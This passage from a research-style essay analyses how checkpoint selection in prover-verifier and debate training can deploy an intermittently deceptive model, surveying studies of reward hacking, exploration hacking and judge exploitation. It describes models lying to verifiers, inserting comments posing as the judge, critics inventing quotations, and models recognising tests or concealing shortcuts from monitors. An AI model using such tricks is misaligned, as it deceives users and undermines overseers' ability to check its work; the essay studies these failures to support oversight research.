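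The random choice solves a problem caused by hidden information. To search from the current position, ReBeL has to assume how the opponent has been playing, because that determines which cards the opponent probably holds. If it always assumed the same computed strategy, an opponent who knew this could exploit its response. Earlier remedies added constraints to the search, which hurt performance. ReBeL instead assumes that both players have followed the randomly chosen iteration. Brown and colleagues prove that it then plays an approximate equilibrium in expectation, if its estimates of the values of later positions are accurate. ReBeL also beat a top professional over 7,500 hands.

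A random draw may pick a very early iteration with an extremely poor strategy. To reduce this risk, Brown and colleagues recommend algorithms such as Linear CFR, which weights each iteration by its number. In a run of 1,000 iterations, the first 100 make up 10% of an equally weighted average but only about 1% of a linearly weighted one. Linear CFR applies the same weights to the regrets, which keeps the averaging argument valid. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) criticises ReBeL for assuming that its search during play exactly matches its search during training, which prevents the program from searching longer or further ahead when it plays.

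Brown and Sandholm (2019), in *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker*, used averages for the strategy that Pluribus computes in advance, though they acknowledge that CFR's average has no equilibrium guarantee in six-player poker. For the first betting round, Pluribus uses the average strategy from training. For later rounds, they averaged snapshots saved every 200 minutes, which cut memory use by nearly half. Pluribus stores action probabilities in tables, so this avoids the problem with averaging a network's weights.

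During live play, Pluribus searches for a better strategy and plays the one from the final iteration. Brown and Sandholm explain that the average contains some poor actions that CFR has not completely eliminated. They accept that the final iteration might be more exploitable, but consider it too unpredictable for anyone to exploit in practice. Against five professionals at a time, Pluribus won an average of 48 thousandths of a big blind per hand over 10,000 hands, with a standard error of 25.

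The argument from unpredictability is weaker for a language model, because a deployed checkpoint stays the same while Pluribus computes new strategies as it plays. An opponent can question the checkpoint repeatedly and learn how it tends to respond. The concern about poor actions applies more directly, since deception is the action the developer wants to eliminate.

### Who benefits from the average

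An equilibrium strategy limits how much the player who uses it can lose. In the check-or-trust game, no prover can make the averaged verifier lose more than 0.2 per answer on average, but a prover could make some saved verifiers lose 0.8 if it knew which one it faced. A developer who deploys the verifier as a monitor therefore has a good reason to deploy the average, with a new draw for each answer.

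The averaged prover gets similar protection by deceiving on 20% of answers, but this doesn't benefit its users. Checkpoint 1 would earn nothing against a verifier who always trusts, but its users would get only honest answers. Giving later checkpoints more weight would reduce the influence of a poor start to training but would not remove the deception, which returns in every cycle.

Deploying the averaged prover makes more sense if equilibrium play is honest, as in the prover-estimator theorem. It may also be reasonable if the developer cannot reliably tell which checkpoints are honest. A developer who uses imitation could instead remove known lies from the data before training the final network. That network would no longer be the average and might be easier to exploit, though this matters little to the users of a prover. However, any undetected lies would remain in the data.

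Drawing a checkpoint for each conversation hides the choice from an opponent but does not protect the user who gets a bad one. Suppose each conversation has ten answers. About half of the users would receive no lies, while the quarter who got checkpoint 3 would receive five on average. With a new draw for each answer, every user would receive two lies on average, and about 89% would receive at least one. A network that imitated whole conversations would reproduce the pattern from drawing once per conversation, because an early lie would make later lies more likely.

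## How can choosing a checkpoint produce an intermittently deceptive model?

A developer who cannot deploy the average has to choose one checkpoint. In the check-or-trust loop, the four checkpoints have an average deception rate of 20%, but five plausible selection rules each give a different outcome.

| Rule | Checkpoint chosen | Deception rate |
|---|---|---|
| Last checkpoint | Wherever training stops | 0, 0, 50% or 30% |
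| Highest reward | 3 | 50% |
| Random draw | Any | 20% in expectation |
| Least exploitable prover | 4 | 30% |
| Pair with the smallest duality gap | 1 | 0 |

With the first rule, the outcome depends on the length of the run. A developer who stops at checkpoint 2 gets a prover that never deceives, but stopping one checkpoint later produces a prover that lies half the time. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) say in *Uncertainty-Guided Checkpoint Selection for Reinforcement Finetuning of Large Language Models* that developers commonly deploy the last checkpoint even though nothing guarantees that it performs well.

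### Choosing by reward

The prover's expected reward in the check-or-trust game can also be written as

0.2 − 2.5(p − 0.2)(q − 0.4),

where p is the deception rate and q the checking rate. The prover can therefore beat the game's value of 0.2 in two ways. It can deceive on more than 20% of answers while the verifier checks fewer than 40%, or deceive on fewer than 20% while the verifier checks more than 40%. Honesty earns at most 0.5, against a verifier that always checks, but deception can earn up to 1. Any checkpoint with an expected reward above 0.5 must deceive on more than half of its answers.

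Checkpoint 3 has the loop's highest reward, 0.425, because the model deceives often there while the verifier is lax. A developer who stops training when reward stops rising would also end up near this checkpoint.

Selecting the highest score is a form of optimisation, even though it changes no weights. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, makes this point about choosing among a model's outputs, and it applies to checkpoints too. Suppose one checkpoint in 100 has learned to fool the judge and therefore scores highest. A random draw would deploy it with 1% probability, while the highest-reward rule would deploy it every time. Errors that leave the ranking unchanged, such as overrating every checkpoint by the same amount, would not affect the choice.

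In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) observed the problem in a language model that learned to solve maths problems for a weaker AI judge. When the model trained without a critic, its reward kept rising after its accuracy began to fall. Choosing the checkpoint with the highest reward would have meant choosing one from after accuracy peaked.

Testing checkpoints on new questions solves only part of this problem. *PragReST* (2026) describes a method that saves a checkpoint at every training step and picks the one with the highest score on a separate set of questions. This guards against choosing a checkpoint that has merely memorised its training questions. But the same judge scores both sets, so a checkpoint that exploits the judge's errors can still score highest. In an oversight game, the developer would also have to decide which verifier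 the checkpoints face on the new questions. If each prover faced the verifier saved with it, checkpoint 3 would again score highest.

Nguyen and colleagues propose ranking checkpoints by their reward on the training questions about which the model was least certain. They tested this rule on three models of up to about one billion parameters, with ten checkpoints per run. After training on grade-school maths, the checkpoints it chose for Falcon3-1B scored 20.2% on a harder test, compared with 18.5% for those with the highest training reward and 17.5% for the last checkpoint. On another test, the last checkpoint scored 4.8% and the rule's choices scored 3.8%. These experiments used maths problems with known answers. In an oversight game, the judge may make the most errors on the questions that are hardest for the model, so the rule could favour checkpoints that exploit those errors.

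### Choosing the least exploitable prover

A developer could instead ask how well each prover would do against the verifier that is worst for it. The prover's payoff is linear in the checking rate, so the worst verifier either always trusts, which leaves the prover p, or always checks, which leaves it 0.5 − 1.5p:

worst-case payoff = min(p, 0.5 − 1.5p).

- The honest provers at checkpoints 1 and 2 get min(0, 0.5) = 0.
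- The prover at checkpoint 3 gets min(0.5, −0.25) = −0.25.
- The prover at checkpoint 4 gets min(0.3, 0.05) = 0.05.

The least exploitable prover therefore deceives on 30% of its answers. Honest provers rank lower because a verifier can stop checking them, and they then lose the 0.5 they earn from each wasted check. The worst-case payoff is highest at p = 0.2, where the two expressions are equal. Saving more checkpoints would bring the chosen prover's deception rate closer to 20% rather than to zero.

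Choosing the pair of players with the smallest duality gap gives an honest prover, but only by luck. Checkpoint 1 has the smallest gap, 0.25, because its verifier checks 50% of answers, close to the equilibrium rate of 40%. Suppose the run moves in a straight line from checkpoint 4 back to checkpoint 1, and the developer also saves a checkpoint a third of the way along. The prover there deceives on 20% of answers, the verifier checks about 77%, and the gap is 0.18. The developer would choose this checkpoint under both rules.

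A best-iterate guarantee, as Cai and colleagues define it, bounds the smallest duality gap in a run. Even if a developer could measure every gap and pick the checkpoint with the smallest one, the resulting pair would be near equilibrium, which in this game means that the prover sometimes lies.

The ranking changes in the free-checking game, where a prover's worst-case payoff is −p. The honest provers rank first with 0, followed by checkpoint 4 with −0.3 and checkpoint 3 with −0.5. Choosing a checkpoint for low exploitability favors honesty here because the prover is honest at every equilibrium of this game.

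Whether equilibrium play is honest also depends on the judge. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) cites a result that systematic judge errors can let dishonest debaters win. In the free-checking game, suppose the judge sides with the prover on a share m of challenged lies. A challenged lie then earns the prover 2m − 1 on average, which is positive if m is above one half. If the prover can find a kind of lie that fools the judge more than half the time, the least exploitable prover tells such a lie every time.

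### Freezing the prover and training its opponent

Nobody can exactly calculate the worst case for a language model, but a developer can train an opponent to look for it. The 2025 debate safety case sketch from the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) suggests freezing the prover and training its opponent further. This is meant to detect exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying certain well-rewarded strategies so that training cannot reinforce them. If the prover's reward does not fall much, the sketch counts this as evidence that the prover was not exploration hacking.

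The table applies the test to the loop, assuming that the retrained verifier finds its best response. The last column gives the result of the reverse test, which freezes the verifier and trains the prover.

| Checkpoint | Prover's deception rate | Reward before | Reward after verifier retrains | Fall | Prover's gain in reverse test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.75 |
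| 3 | 0.5 | 0.425 | −0.25 | 0.675 | 0.375 |
| 4 | 0.3 | 0.075 | 0.05 | 0.025 | 0.375 |

A fall in the prover's payoff shows that the saved verifier could have responded better to that prover. The fall is largest for the most deceptive prover, at checkpoint 3, so the test would expose it. But the honest prover at checkpoint 1 also loses 0.25, because the verifier learns to stop making unnecessary checks. The prover at checkpoint 4 deceives on 30% of its answers but loses almost nothing, because the verifier already checks 90% of answers.

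The reward left after retraining is more informative than the size of the fall, because it is the prover's worst-case payoff. Checkpoint 4 still ranks first by this measure, for the reasons given above. Because the prover is frozen, the test also misses improvements the prover could make. At checkpoint 2, the reward falls by only 0.05 in the frozen-prover test, but the prover could gain 0.75 by learning to lie. The fall and the gain in the reverse test add up to the duality gap, so a developer needs both tests to know whether training has reached equilibrium.

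A real opponent may fail to find its best response. In *Approximate Exploitability*, Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) trained opponents against frozen game-playing agents and stressed that the result is only a lower bound on exploitability. Their chess opponent learned to beat an agent trained for 50,000 batches of data, but not agents trained for 100,000 or more. They think it failed against those agents because it never won a first game to learn from. Their Go opponent learned to beat an agent that had won every game against two established Go programs. It exploited the agent's mistakes about scoring at the end of the game, when the agent still predicted that it would win.

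A strong general-purpose opponent cannot replace one trained against the particular prover. When Timbers and colleagues matched a program that plays almost exactly at equilibrium against a weak agent in Leduc hold'em, a small poker game, the program won only about 30% of what a best response could have won. In the check-or-trust game, every prover earns exactly 0.2 against an equilibrium verifier, so the payoffs would not distinguish one prover from another.

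*Beyond Reasoning* (2025) reports the same kind of test across the checkpoints of an agent that plays Liar's Poker, a bluffing game. In a three-player version, opponents trained against an early checkpoint won about 1.0 units per round, and those trained against later checkpoints won about 0.25. Giving the opponents a larger network did not improve their results, which makes it less likely that they were too small to find further weaknesses. These scores are also lower bounds on what the best possible opponent could win.

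Starting the opponent from a capable model may help it find a first success. *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021) compares opponents that learn to exploit an agent as a black box with opponents that start from the agent's own networks. But if a prover is suspected of exploration hacking, an opponent that starts from the prover's weights might avoid the same strategies the prover avoids.

The opponent could also lower the prover's reward by fooling the judge. When Kenton and colleagues ran early experiments without a word limit on critiques, the critic soon won on almost every question by exploiting the judge's preference for long answers. An honest prover would also lose reward to such a critic, so a developer would need to check whether the new objections were correct before treating a fall in reward as evidence against the prover.

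### Why a flat reward curve can hide a cycle

The choice of checkpoint would matter much less if the run had stopped cycling, but a flat reward curve doesn't show that it has. In the check-or-trust game, reward barely moves when the cycle is small. For example, deception might swing between 10% and 30% and checking between 30% and 50%, in a circle around the equilibrium. The reward differs from 0.2 by 2.5 times the product of their deviations from equilibrium. Each deviation is zero when the other is largest, so the reward stays between 0.1875 and 0.2125. The mean reward of 1,000 answers has a standard error of about 0.015, so the cycle would be hard to see even though the deception rate triples from its lowest point to its highest.

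Smoothing the rewards can hide larger cycles. The four checkpoints' rewards range from 0.05 to 0.425, but a moving average over exactly one cycle would always be 0.2.

Kenton and colleagues warn that a stable win rate in self-play can conceal changing strategies. To look for such changes, they matched saved models against opponents from slightly earlier and later in training, and they saw no clear cycling. Matching every prover in the loop with every verifier gives these rewards:

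| | Verifier 1 | Verifier 2 | Verifier 3 | Verifier 4 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provers 1 and 2 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.2 |
| Prover 3 | 0.125 | 0.425 | 0.425 | −0.175 | 0.2 |
| Prover 4 | 0.175 | 0.275 | 0.275 | 0.075 | 0.2 |

The cycle appears only in the individual results, where prover 3 does best against verifiers 2 and 3 but worst against verifiers 1 and 4. A tournament among all the saved checkpoints, judged by mean results, would end in a tie between the most deceptive prover and the honest ones. Choosing the prover with the best worst result would again favour prover 4, because it never earns less than 0.075 against these verifiers.

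Matches between neighbouring checkpoints can't always distinguish a slow cycle from progress, because in both cases each player keeps improving against its current opponent. Matches between distant checkpoints can, because late provers should also do well against early verifiers if training is making progress, while in a cycle some late provers will do badly against verifiers from a different phase.

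### Auditing checkpoints directly

A developer with trusted answers to some questions can measure honesty directly by sampling a checkpoint's answers and counting the false ones, which none of these methods does. Suppose an audit of 300 independent answers finds no errors. A checkpoint with error rate e would produce this result with probability (1 − e)³⁰⁰, which is 5% when e is about 1%. If the developer chose the checkpoint before the audit, they can therefore say with 95% confidence that its error rate is at most about 1%.

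The bound is weaker if the developer audits 100 checkpoints and deploys one that passes. If all 100 had an error rate of 1%, each would pass with probability 4.9%, and at least one would pass with probability above 99%. To keep the overall chance of being misled at 5%, each checkpoint may have only a 0.05% chance of passing by luck. Solving

(1 − e)³⁰⁰ = 0.05/100

gives an upper bound of about 2.5%.

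Enlarging every audit enough to bring the bound back down to 1% would take 757 answers per checkpoint, or 75,700 in all. The developer would need only 30,300 if they used the first 300 answers per checkpoint just to choose one, then audited that checkpoint on 300 new answers. *Learning after Execution with Action-Specific Credit* (2026) describes a selection procedure with this structure. It compares six checkpoints on one dataset, fixes the choice, and uses a second dataset only to report final performance. If the chosen checkpoint fails its second audit and the developer tries another, the calculation has to allow for the extra attempt.

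Repeated answers to the same question also weaken the bound. Kenton and colleagues note that such answers are correlated, and that treating them as independent leads to overconfidence. If the 300 answers were ten attempts at each of 30 questions, and attempts at the same question always agreed, the audit would contain only 30 independent observations. The upper bound for a checkpoint chosen in advance would then be about 10%.

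To save effort, a developer might audit only some checkpoints. *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026) measures reward hacking at several points in each training run, using a selection rule that suits runs in which reward climbs. The rule selects the first checkpoint, then each later one whose reward is at least 0.05 higher than that of the last one selected. It always includes the checkpoint with the highest reward. In the check-or-trust loop, this rule would select checkpoints 1 and 3. The audit would include the worst prover but miss the one at checkpoint 4, however many times the loop repeated.

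The larger difficulty is that audits need trusted answers, and developers use oversight games because they lack such answers. UK AISI's sketch makes the same point about checking a system's outputs directly. If auditors catch only half of all lies, the 1% bound becomes 2%, and if they share the judge's blind spots, there may be no useful bound. Auditors can reliably check answers to questions with known solutions, such as maths problems, but a model that answers these honestly may still lie when giving research advice.

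The model's internal state may also provide evidence. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, trained models with rewards that could favor bluffing. On one logic task, a simple classifier fitted to the model's internal activations before this training could still identify the truth after the model's honesty collapsed. A developer could use such a classifier to compare checkpoints on questions without known answers, but would first need to validate it on questions with known ones.

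The bound also assumes that the model behaves the same way in deployment as it does in the audit. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's behaviour depends on what it believes will be rewarded, using checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. They fine-tuned copies of each checkpoint on documents that made opposite claims about what its grader rewarded, then gave the copies a task they could complete only by breaking a promise to be honest. A late checkpoint broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents said that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% when they said that it rewarded honesty. For an earlier checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%. Højmark and colleagues also found models that recognised such evaluations as tests and chose their answers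 accordingly. An audit that looks like a test of honesty could therefore underestimate deception, and by more at some checkpoints than at others.

### Deception between checkpoints and within one

"Intermittently deceptive" can describe a run in which some checkpoints lie and others don't, or a single checkpoint that lies on some of its answers. The check-or-trust loop contains both, but two simpler runs show one each. In run A, one checkpoint in five lies on every answer and the rest never lie. In run B, every checkpoint lies on 20% of its answers. The average deception rate is 20% in both runs.

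- **Random draw.** In run A, the developer has a 20% chance of deploying a prover that always lies. In run B, the developer is certain to deploy one that lies on a fifth of its answers.
- **Reward.** In run A, a lying checkpoint has the highest reward if its verifier is lax enough. In run B, every checkpoint earns exactly 0.2 however often the verifier checks, so reward reveals nothing.
- **Exploitability.** In run A, the liars have a worst-case payoff of −1 and the honest provers 0, so a successful frozen-prover test rules out the liars. In run B, every prover has a worst-case payoff of 0.2, the best possible, and would rank above an honest one.
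- **Audit.** In run A, one answer with a known truth exposes a liar. In run B, a prover has an 11% chance of getting through ten answers without a lie, but practically no chance of getting through 300.

The last-checkpoint rule detects neither kind because it involves no measurement. Comparing audits across checkpoints would reveal the changes in run A, but the rates in run B would be the same at every checkpoint.

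Language models can lie in some answers and not others. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) reports a model that deceived in 21% of cases, and in 17–18% after training aimed at honesty. Bottman and Oblomkov also observed partial honesty, and it changed during training. On a harder version of their logic task, a model's honesty fell to between 4% and 15% and was still at most 47% after 160 steps. When they trained the same model with a more generous payoff first, then cut the payoff to the same level, it remained at least 67% honest in all three runs. Two checkpoints trained under the same final reward can therefore differ widely in honesty, so a developer can't infer one checkpoint's rate from another's.

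An audit can also miss lies confined to one kind of question. If that kind makes up 1% of questions, a random sample of 300 answers would include no answers to such questions about 5% of the time. Auditing a single answer to such a question would reveal the lying, but the auditor would need to know which kind to ask about.

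## What happened across checkpoints in trained provers, verifiers and debaters?

Several of the experiments below show honesty or accuracy changing a great deal between checkpoints, mostly in one direction. None shows a full cycle, in which both players of an oversight game move away from one way of playing and later return to it because of each other's incentives. Few could have detected a cycle, because that requires measuring both players repeatedly over a long run, on questions with trusted answers, and most experiments report on a final model or a handful of training rounds.

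### Small networks that settled

Anil and colleagues trained pairs of small neural networks on two tasks. One was the toy problem for which they had proved convergence, where the prover sees a bit and is rewarded when the verifier outputs 1, whatever the bit is. The verifier took five learning steps for each of the prover's. After about 400 iterations, the verifier had learned which message it could rely on, and this led the prover to the intended equilibrium.

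In the other task, the verifier had to identify the colour of a plus sign in a 10×10 image but could look at only part of it. The prover told the verifier where to look and always argued for the same colour. After training, the prover sent the right location when the plus sign was that colour. When the plus sign was a different colour, the prover sent the location of the most misleading patch it could find, and the verifier rejected the claim.

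Anil and colleagues tested each trained verifier by freezing it and optimising the prover, or its individual messages, against it. They do not treat accuracy during training as a measure of success, because a verifier can score well by spotting a quirk that happens to accompany one prover's false claims, and the next prover may not have the same quirk. The frozen verifiers accepted almost no false claims in either task, while verifiers that had trained with a fully cooperative prover accepted all of them. This is good evidence that the last verifier checkpoint was robust, but Anil and colleagues did not run the test on earlier checkpoints.

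### One model in two roles

In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) played the game with language models from the GPT-4 family, aiming for correct, easy-to-check solutions to grade-school maths problems. A single model played both a helpful and a sneaky prover, depending on its prompt. The helpful prover earned reward for correct solutions that convinced the verifier, and the sneaky prover for wrong solutions that convinced it. In the main run, the verifier had about a thousandth of the prover's training compute.

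Each round had two phases:

1. The verifier started from its original weights and learned to score correct solutions above wrong ones.
2. The prover started from its original weights and trained by reinforcement learning against that verifier.

Only the verifier's training data changed from round to round. The data mixed solutions from the original prover with solutions from the provers of all earlier rounds, and half of each prover's solutions were wrong.

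This design removes some of the causes of cycling. The verifier cannot lose a skill through disuse, because it relearns everything each round from data that include old lies. It also always has lies to find, because the sneaky role gets no reward for honest answers. Only the verifier's side resembles fictitious play, since the verifier responds to the average of past provers while the prover responds to the latest verifier.

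The averaging theorem does not apply here because the game is not zero-sum. The helpful prover and the verifier both gain when the verifier accepts a correct solution. Kirchner and colleagues prove a different result for a version in which the verifier commits first and the prover can be any function from problems to solutions. At equilibrium, the helpful prover always produces correct solutions, and the verifier accepts them and rejects all wrong ones. They have no guarantee that neural networks will find such an equilibrium efficiently.

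### Within a round

During the prover's phase, the verifier's scores for both roles rise steadily, but the share of correct solutions does not. The helpful prover's accuracy mostly rises, then falls at the end of the round. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that this happens because the two roles share weights. In the first few rounds, the sneaky prover's wrong solutions eventually score at least as high as the helpful prover's correct ones.

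In the main run, that was the signal to stop. Kirchner and colleagues used other rules for other versions of the training:

| Training | When the prover's phase ends |
|---|---|
| Main run | The sneaky prover's wrong solutions are as convincing as the helpful prover's correct ones |
| Reward that puts the assigned role first | As above, and the sneaky prover is correct less than 5% of the time |
| Reward for convincing the verifier, with no roles | Accuracy averages below 20% over the last 80 steps |
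| Some other runs | After 4,000 or 8,000 steps |

Rounds that stopped early showed no qualitative difference from those of fixed length. The first three rules require known answers, so a developer could not use them on the questions oversight games are meant for.

These rules continue training until the sneaky prover succeeds, which gives the next verifier strong lies to train on but takes the helpful prover past its best accuracy for the round. Kirchner and colleagues still used each round's last checkpoint when they asked people to judge the helpful prover's solutions. A developer who wanted to give users the most accurate helpful prover could save an earlier checkpoint for deployment and continue the round only to collect lies.

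The version without roles shows the danger of the last checkpoint most clearly, because the prover can give correct or incorrect solutions and is rewarded only by the verifier's score. In rounds where the prover finds a weakness, it starts out solving problems but ends up wrong on more than 80% of them, while the verifier still gives it high scores. The next round starts again from the original weights, so accuracy plotted over several rounds would repeatedly fall and recover. The recovery comes from the restart, not from the verifier's response.

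Kirchner and colleagues faced another stopping problem when they trained a prover only for correct answers, with no verifier. People given 45 seconds per solution judged its solutions less accurately and more slowly after 7,000 training steps than after 3,000. Some later solutions were largely unintelligible even though their answers were right. An earlier checkpoint would have been less accurate but easier to check. Kirchner and colleagues say they know of no principled way to stop early for legibility. Accuracy on these problems takes little effort to measure at every checkpoint, whereas measuring legibility took a study with paid contractors.

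### Across rounds

Kirchner and colleagues tested whether later verifiers were harder to fool by freezing them and training new provers only in the sneaky role. They counted the training steps each new prover needed to succeed. This number generally rose over five rounds, and larger verifiers took more steps to fool. When the verifier had a hundredth of the prover's compute, no attack after the initial round succeeded within 8,000 steps. A verifier with a thousandth of the prover's compute remained vulnerable to two of the three kinds of attack until round 4.

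When the verifier had a ten-thousandth of the prover's compute, training became unstable and produced weak provers. A verifier as large as the prover did not become more robust from round to round, perhaps because a sneaky prover can more easily simulate the mistakes of a similar model. Kirchner and colleagues could not rule out poorly chosen training settings as the cause in either case.

The clearest reversal came when the prover's reward changed. The main run used a score-first reward called Signed Relative Convincingness. A solution with a below-average verifier score receives −1, whether or not it fits the prover's role. A solution with an above-average score gains its margin over the average if it fits the role and loses the same amount if it does not. A helpful prover can therefore lose more for a correct solution that scores below average (−1) than for a wrong one that scores 0.6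 above average (−0.6).

The alternative was a role-first reward called Correctness-Gated Convincingness, which pays the verifier's score for any solution that fits the role and −2 for any other. This is closer to the equilibrium theorem, which requires every solution that fits the role to earn more than every one that does not, but it trained worse. The number of steps the sneaky prover needed to fool the verifier fell from round 1 to round 3 and rose again only from round 5. A developer who stopped after round 3 would have had a verifier that was easier to fool than the one from round 1.

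This could be part of a cycle, in which the verifier learns to catch new lies and becomes worse at catching old ones. Another explanation, from Kirchner and colleagues, is that the two roles developed different writing styles. A verifier can then separate correct from wrong solutions by style without learning to check the maths. To test this, they trained a very small model to tell which role had written a solution. Under the role-first reward, the roles stayed easy to tell apart throughout training. Under the score-first reward, the small model separated them almost perfectly by the end of the first round but did little better than chance in the last.

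The evidence on style makes their explanation plausible but does not rule out a cycle. Matching each round's sneaky prover with the verifiers from every other round would help test for one, because in a cycle some old lies would start to work again. The comparison between the rewards is also uneven. Kirchner and colleagues tuned the mix of old and new data for the score-first reward, at one verifier size, according to whether robustness increased across rounds, then used the same mix for the role-first reward. Some of the steady progress under the score-first reward may therefore come from that tuning.

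In the main study, where 75 contractors made 15,983 judgements, people also checked the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately when the solutions came from later rounds. In an earlier pilot, contractors' accuracy on the sneaky prover's solutions declined over the rounds. The pilot had only ten contractors, who saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue may have affected the result. GPT-4's ratings also suggest that the sneaky solutions became subtler. Later ones still contained at least one step that GPT-4 rated very low, but the rest of the reasoning looked sounder. The final weights therefore produced both the most checkable solutions and the subtlest false ones, depending on the prompt.

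### Keeping the answer fixed

A later design removes the prover's choice of answer from the game. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) first trains a "solver" for correctness alone, then freezes it. A second model, the translator, rewrites the solver's solution so that a smaller verifier can check it. The translator must keep the solver's answer in its faithful role and argue for a wrong one in its sneaky role.

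Kim and Lee used a 7-billion-parameter Llama model as solver and translator, and a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model as verifier. On 1,024 test problems, the faithful translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time. Accuracy was 56.9%, compared with 57.0% for the solver alone. Their version of the original game reached only 22.3%, although they note that it didn't let the prover reason before writing its proof, which may have lowered its accuracy. According to Kim and Lee, the original game had reduced accuracy by about 20 percentage points, from 80% for a prover trained only to be correct to 60% for the game-trained prover.

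The main benefit for a developer choosing a checkpoint is that a faithful translator gives the same answers whichever round it comes from, so only the explanations can get better or worse. The answers are still no more honest than the solver's, and the solver learned from known answers, which developers can't assume they have in an oversight game.

The sneaky translator needed more steps to fool the verifier in the second round than in the first. Kim and Lee show only these two rounds, which is too few to tell whether robustness would later have declined. They also train their verifier more heavily on recent rounds than Kirchner and colleagues do. Each round counts twice as much as the one before, so after five rounds the latest makes up 52% of the total weight and the earliest 3%, compared with 20% each under equal weighting. A verifier trained this way adapts faster to new lies, but over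 many rounds old lies would be more likely to work again.

### Debates before and after training

Chen and colleagues trained no weights in the debate experiment that accompanies their theory of noisy best responses. They had copies of GPT-3.5 debate 100 reading-comprehension questions for up to five rounds. One copy defended the correct answer, another defended a tempting wrong one, and a third judged without seeing the text. The judge chose the correct answer more often when the debaters both saw noisy versions of its scores and sampled their words at random.

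The improvement over a version without noise had a p-value of 0.045, which is weak evidence because the test was one-tailed and Chen and colleagues tried three kinds of noise. A two-tailed test would roughly double the p-value, and correcting for three comparisons would triple it. The experiment also provides no evidence about checkpoints, because its rounds were turns in a conversation and the models did not change.

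*Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) trained debaters after earlier attempts had failed to make judges significantly more accurate. But it assigned each debater a side, which was wrong half of the time. The debaters could not learn to choose more or less honest answers, so the study does not test whether debate makes honesty the best strategy. Guan and Hou's prover-estimator runs allow that choice but, as described earlier, never came near equilibrium.

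The most informative run for this question comes from Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind. A generator proposes a solution to a maths problem, and a critic argues that it is wrong. Both are the same Gemini model with different prompts, and a weaker, frozen model judges eight times. The generator's reward is the share r of verdicts it wins, and the critic's is 1 − r. Training doesn't use the known answers, so they provide an independent measure of accuracy at every stage.

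Without a critic, accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then declined as the generator learned to mislead the judge. One of its tricks, inserting comments that seemed to come from the judge, appeared in about 90% of solutions 30% of the way through training and in almost all by 60%. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed close to that for the rest of the run. Training on the known answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between that and the peak without a critic.

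These figures combine four debate runs, which could hide cycles that were out of step with each other. If accuracy in each run swung four points either side of its mean, at random phases, the combined curve would typically swing only about two. Kenton and colleagues checked the runs with different word limits and found similar dynamics and peaks, which makes a large hidden swing less likely.

They also matched each saved generator with critics from 5% of the run earlier and 5% later. Later generators won more often against the same critic until about 40% of the way through the run, and later critics won more often against the same generator until about 25%. After about 40%, neither player improved consistently. This is evidence against both continued progress and a large, slow cycle, since the two would look alike in these matches. The test could still miss a fast cycle. For example, if a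 cycle took exactly 5% of the run, both players would be back where they started in every comparison.

The run also did not reach the conditions that Irving and colleagues feared, in which honest debaters have no lies to expose and forget how to expose them. Even at its peak, the generator got about a quarter of its answers wrong, so the critic always had real errors to find. The critic's reward also favoured attacking every answer, right or wrong.

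The critic became less honest during training. Its prompt told it to confirm correct solutions, and early in training it often did. Late in training it rarely did, and instead raised minor ambiguities in the problem's wording. When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge, the critic invented quotations and claimed that the generator had misread the question. A developer who deployed the last generator would have got roughly the best accuracy of the run, but the last critic would have given less honest advice than an early one.

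Kenton and colleagues describe a concurrent experiment with a similar split, in which the generator became more accurate while the critic learned to win with spurious objections. The two experiments gave conflicting results on whether debate makes the judge more or less reliable over training, but in both the critic's honesty declined and did not recover. A critic that earns reward only when the judge rejects the answer has no incentive to become honest again.

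In another test, Kenton and colleagues told the generator to give wrong answers. Training overrode the prompt because solving the problem was an easier way to win, and accuracy rose to about its usual peak, with most answers correct. With a weakened judge and no critic, accuracy then fell again as the generator learned to fool the judge with persuasive wrong answers. Of these runs, this one came closest to a return to dishonesty, but only the generator was learning, and the frozen judge could not adapt to stop deception from winning.

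It is unsettled whether the critic needs to be trained. In preliminary runs by Kenton and colleagues, using a frozen critic did no better than using none, but they also cite a study that used repeated sampling in place of training and found that optimising the critic added little. If a frozen critic were good enough, the generator would be learning against a fixed target, so the two could not cycle.

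### Attackers and defenders

Researchers have run longer contests between attacking and defending models to make the defenders safer. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) reports that attacker and defender evolved together, and the defender became more robust than one trained against fixed attacks. In *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026), attack success dipped whenever defenders adapted, but later attackers did better than earlier ones against nearly all saved defender checkpoints, early and late.

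The attacker's steady improvement against old defenders suggests that it was accumulating skill rather than cycling. The rises and dips in its success rate can look like a cycle when only the current pair of models is visible. Because the attacker's task never changes, this result does not show that a player who is free to be honest would stay honest.

### Changes between snapshots of released models

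Evidence from outside oversight games also suggests that honesty can differ between snapshots of one model. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 (2025) reports that Apollo Research, an outside tester, advised against releasing an early snapshot because it deceived so often in their tests. Anthropic released a later version. The choice of snapshot mattered to users, and it depended on testing the model directly.

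Such a test can mislead if it relies on what the model reports. Suppose an early checkpoint takes forbidden shortcuts on 30% of tasks and mentions all of them in its written reasoning, while a later one takes them on 40% and mentions only a quarter of them. The rate of reported shortcuts would fall from 30% to 10%, so a developer using that rate might choose the later checkpoint, which conceals shortcuts on 30% of tasks.

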